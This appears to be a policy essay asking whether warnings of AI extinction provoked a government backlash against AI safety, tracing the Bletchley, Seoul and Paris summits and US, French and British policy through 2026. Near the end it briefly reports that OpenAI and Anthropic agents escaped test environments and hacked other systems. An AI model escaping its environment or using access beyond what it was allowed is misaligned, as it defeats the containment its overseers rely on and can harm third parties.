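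The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something closer to a moderate safety proposal. Sixteen companies promised to identify and manage severe risks from their models, and to publish their plans by the Paris summit. But the Korean hosts had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name and added innovation and inclusion to its themes. Many countries and officials did not attend, and Semafor relayed one journalist's view that the movement towards a global agreement was faltering.

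France called its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Its final statement praised the two earlier meetings and listed "safe" among the qualities AI should have, but the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial commitments to safety in it.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain, China and France | About 60 countries, including China, France and India, but not the US or Britain |
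| Catastrophic risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm; problems of control; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No discussion of catastrophic harm or loss of control |
| Main aims | Shared evidence on frontier risks and policies to address them | Open, inclusive and ethical AI; innovation; sustainability |
| Next steps on safety | A research network and more safety summits | Nothing substantial |

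The organisers also kept moderate safety work away from the main events. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city and that Bengio's report was discussed in a back room.

US Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to quotations published by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

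The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation. The European Policy Centre says the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations. The final statement doesn't discuss existential risk, so that part of the objection may have concerned a draft. A British spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

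Some people who worry about AI risk were glad that the US and UK refused to sign the Paris declaration. Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who thought the US shouldn't sign a text that ignored biological weapons and loss of control. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government had turned against safety.

### What each explanation predicts

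The backlash claim competes with several other explanations, and they imply different things about when the shift began and who moved.

| Explanation | When the shift should begin | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash against talk of extinction | After the warnings of 2023 | Governments that had taken the warnings up, especially Britain |
| New US administration | After the November 2024 election | The US, then its allies |
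| Competition with China | Gradually, as the race intensified | The US |
| DeepSeek's new model | After January 2025 | The US and others competing with Chinese companies |
| European worry about competitiveness | While the EU was settling its AI rules | EU countries |
| The host's industrial interests | Once France took charge of the summit | France |
| Lobbying | When costly rules were close to adoption | Countries whose companies the rules would affect |
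| No catastrophe | Gradually, with a reversal after serious incidents | All countries |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Lobbyists can use talk of extinction to make a proposed rule look silly, so lobbying and backlash are hard to separate.

### France had already changed its mind

France shifted first, around the time of Bletchley. In 2022 it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves so that European firms could compete in "the global race of AI".

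The French government signed the Bletchley Declaration at about the time it was resisting rules on the kind of model the declaration covered. Much of the difference between the Bletchley and Paris summits came from the change of host, and France's position may have changed very little between them.

The dates also rule out Donald Trump and DeepSeek as the origin of France's programme. Pouget (2024) reported in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* on 24 July that France had given frontier risks a lower priority, more than three months before Trump's election and about six months before DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model. Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, was already promising "concrete action" that week, according to the headline of Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

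France had a commercial reason to shift the summits' focus away from safety. The French AI company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, a few months before France opposed the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the event as a showcase for Mistral and other French firms. Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

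The explanation based on European competitiveness also fits the timing and accounts for more countries. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the EU that regulation especially burdened young technology companies. At the summit, EU leaders made clear that competition had become their main concern, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act.

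Weiss-Blatt connects these complaints to alarm. In her account, campaigners frightened officials into adopting strict laws, which the officials then regretted because of the economic cost. She quotes Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act, as saying that Europe may have set the bar too high.

The AI Act doesn't fit that sequence well, because even its provisions on general-purpose AI predate the 2023 open letters on AI risk. Alarm may have helped those provisions survive the final negotiations, but regret about the Act's cost isn't mainly regret about heeding predictions of doom.

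### "Science, not science fiction"

The best evidence for a backlash is what the French organisers said. Bouverot described the time around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment" and said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. In her opening address, she called for a move from science fiction to real-world applications, according to techUK's *AI Action Summit*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that banners in the main hall read "Science, not Science Fiction".

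The organisers also treated moderate measures much as one would expect from a negative flank effect. Bengio's report, written by about 100 scientists, summarised the scientific consensus on AI risks, and the companies' frameworks were voluntary plans for managing risk. Neither depended on a p(doom) of 95%, yet both ended up outside the main programme of a summit whose hosts mocked science fiction. An official who associated all work on severe AI risks with predictions of extinction would probably have left them out too.

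But an official who wanted to attract investors and protect Mistral might have done the same. The French government's AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, largely dismissed frontier risks as hype in its March 2024 report. Pouget explains that the commission was worried about power and suspected that dominant American companies would benefit if governments used these risks to justify barriers to entry. It saw an American rule on reporting foreign AI training as an attempt to slow down other countries and spy on their companies.

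US Vice President JD Vance made nearly the same complaint about incumbents. People can make this complaint whenever someone proposes rules that small companies would struggle to follow, whether the highest published estimate of doom is 10% or 99%. Talk of extinction gave the French a good slogan, but they had independent reasons to want a different summit.

Bouverot denied that France had changed the global conversation. She thought it had already changed and that the summit reflected this. Her remark is some evidence of a wider reaction against alarm, though a host has an interest in presenting its choices as a response to the public mood.

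### The American turn

The shift in official US policy came mainly with the change of administration. Joe Biden's government had backed Bletchley, founded its own AI Safety Institute and negotiated voluntary commitments with companies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later.

The change then spread through organisations where America has great influence. The G7's 2023 code of conduct covered tests for severe risks, but Kraus points out that the group's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety". Allies who wanted to avoid quarrels with Trump had a reason to leave it out.

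Competition with China explains some of the earlier movement. In May 2024, while Biden was still in office, Chuck Schumer's Senate working group published AI guidance that stressed federal support for research and keeping America's lead. In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that lawmakers preferred the risks of American AI to those of Chinese AI. He thought the safety movement had "probably peaked in March 2023" with the pause letter, which he called a bad idea that got nowhere.

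Cowen's dates count against the view that Trump caused the whole shift. They also count against Cowen's own claim that the movement is dead, since Bletchley, the American and British institutes and the Seoul commitments all came after its supposed peak.

DeepSeek's R1 model came too late to explain much of the shift. It was released about three weeks before the Paris summit and caused record losses for shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The Japan Times (2025) says the change of focus in Paris came "in the shadow" of DeepSeek's success. The model probably made delegates more anxious about falling behind, but France had chosen the summit's name and priorities months earlier.

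Some Republicans distrusted "AI safety", often because they associated it with the left. Kraus notes that one of Vance's four main points in Paris was the need to keep AI free of "ideological bias". In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. This guilt by association hurt moderates, but people who predicted extinction weren't the source of it.

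### Britain changed the least

Britain's conduct is hard to reconcile with the backlash claim. Its government had organised the Bletchley meeting, which critics mocked as obsessed with doom, so it had the strongest reason to distance itself from the alarm. Labour, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, could also have blamed its predecessors for the meeting. Yet Britain kept its institute, and it declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it found the text too weak on security.

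On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

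MacCarthy thinks the old name had misled people into seeing such institutes as "hot-beds of concern about existential risk", and that the new one corrected this. If so, the renaming is a small example of moderates being harmed by their association with radicals. The harm was limited to the name, since the institute kept testing models and gained a team to study criminal misuse.

However, Kyle's explanation doesn't mention extinction, and the topics he excluded, bias and free speech, concern people who often accuse the doomers of distracting from present harms. Kyle may also have wanted to please Washington. Later that year, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained a duty to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

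### Waiting for a disaster

By 2025 many people had used AI for two years without seeing a catastrophe. In August, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Fortune (2025). One of his reasons was that AI had not spiralled into an uncontrollable superintelligence.

His conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the predictions were about systems that nobody had built yet. But officials with limited time may well reason this way, and interest would then fade gradually in many countries at once. The companies' rapidly growing revenue would add to the effect, because officials would see what regulation might put at risk.

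Extreme warnings could make interest in AI safety fade faster when no disaster follows. Someone who has heard that AI will kill everyone may be more reassured by two uneventful years than someone who has heard only that companies should test their models. This is the most plausible way for extreme claims to have contributed to the shift, and it doesn't require a sudden backlash in 2024. It also implies that interest should return quickly once AI does something alarming.

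The extreme claims can't explain the timing without some such delay, because they were already public when governments met at Bletchley. Eliezer Yudkowsky had published his TIME essay seven months before, and Leahy's remark and Hendrycks's estimate of 80% also date from 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risk that year, which Weiss-Blatt calls the year of AI panic. She even credits the campaigners with having "shattered" the Overton window.

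Alarm may therefore have raised safety's place on the agenda before lowering it. Suppose safety's prominence would have stayed at 3 out of 10 without talk of extinction, but with such talk it rose to 8 in 2023 and fell to 4 in 2025. An observer would see a 4-point loss between the two summits and might blame the radicals, although safety would still be a point higher than it would have been without them. ChatGPT probably contributed more to Bletchley than the radicals did, but either way, comparing 2023 with 2025 mistakenly treats an unusually good year for safety as normal.

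### Safety returns in 2026

The shift looked secure at the start of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was warning in January that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race with China. In February, India held the next summit in New Delhi and named it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title.

The American government then did much of what moderates had been asking for. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto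 AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The government's interest in the newest and strongest models suggests that it was worried about what they could do. An election can't explain the reversal, because Trump and Vance were still in office. The incidents that became famous that summer can't explain it either, because OpenAI disclosed its escaped agents on 21 July, several weeks after the order. The government's political quarrels with Anthropic may have affected how it treated that company, but they don't explain the restrictions on OpenAI.

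Extreme estimates are an unlikely cause. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published their book nine months earlier without any visible effect on the White House, and Jacob Coxon did not resign from Anthropic until September.

Incidents probably mattered more for what came next. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents give investigators specific events to examine, which a p(doom) estimate doesn't.

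Trump and Xi Jinping also began to discuss the subject. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

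These talks show interest more than commitment. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the access framework.

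### The same warning at different times

Several people have resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of their words and their circumstances. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives figures for their audiences on X.

| Person who resigned | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
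| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million |

Coxon reached at least 16 times as many people as Leike and about 100 times as many as Sharma. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is much milder than Coxon's "gambling with our lives". Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was also alarming, yet it reached the fewest people.

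Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become hostile to AI for other reasons. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The July incident at OpenAI and the employees' letter that followed had also put loss of control in the news.

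Chance may also have helped. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it themselves. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. If a few well-placed accounts happened to share Coxon's post early on, its enormous audience would be weak evidence about either his argument or the political climate. Three resignations are too few to separate these causes.

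Politicians also responded differently. Within about two days of Coxon's announcement, Senator Cruz, who had treated safety standards as left-wing censorship 17 months earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". His remark did not commit him to any law, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if years of alarm had made Republicans unwilling to touch the subject.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread public concern about AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

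Single polls can't show whether alarm raised or lowered concern, and "somewhat concerned" includes people who rarely think about the subject. But a public that scorned warnings about extinction would be unlikely to give these answers. If there was a backlash in 2024 and 2025, it was mostly among officials, commentators and people in the industry.

Safety returned to government agendas while the radicals were louder than they had been at Bletchley, so alarm had not permanently discredited it. But alarm may have made it easier for governments to neglect safety while AI seemed harmless. Even temporary neglect could have done harm, because the Paris summit was supposed to follow up on the promises companies had made in Seoul.

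Trump's words and actions suggest that officials' opinion of doomers may have little effect on their policy. He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax in September 2026, three months after he ordered a framework for early access to new models and two months before he talked about guardrails with Xi.
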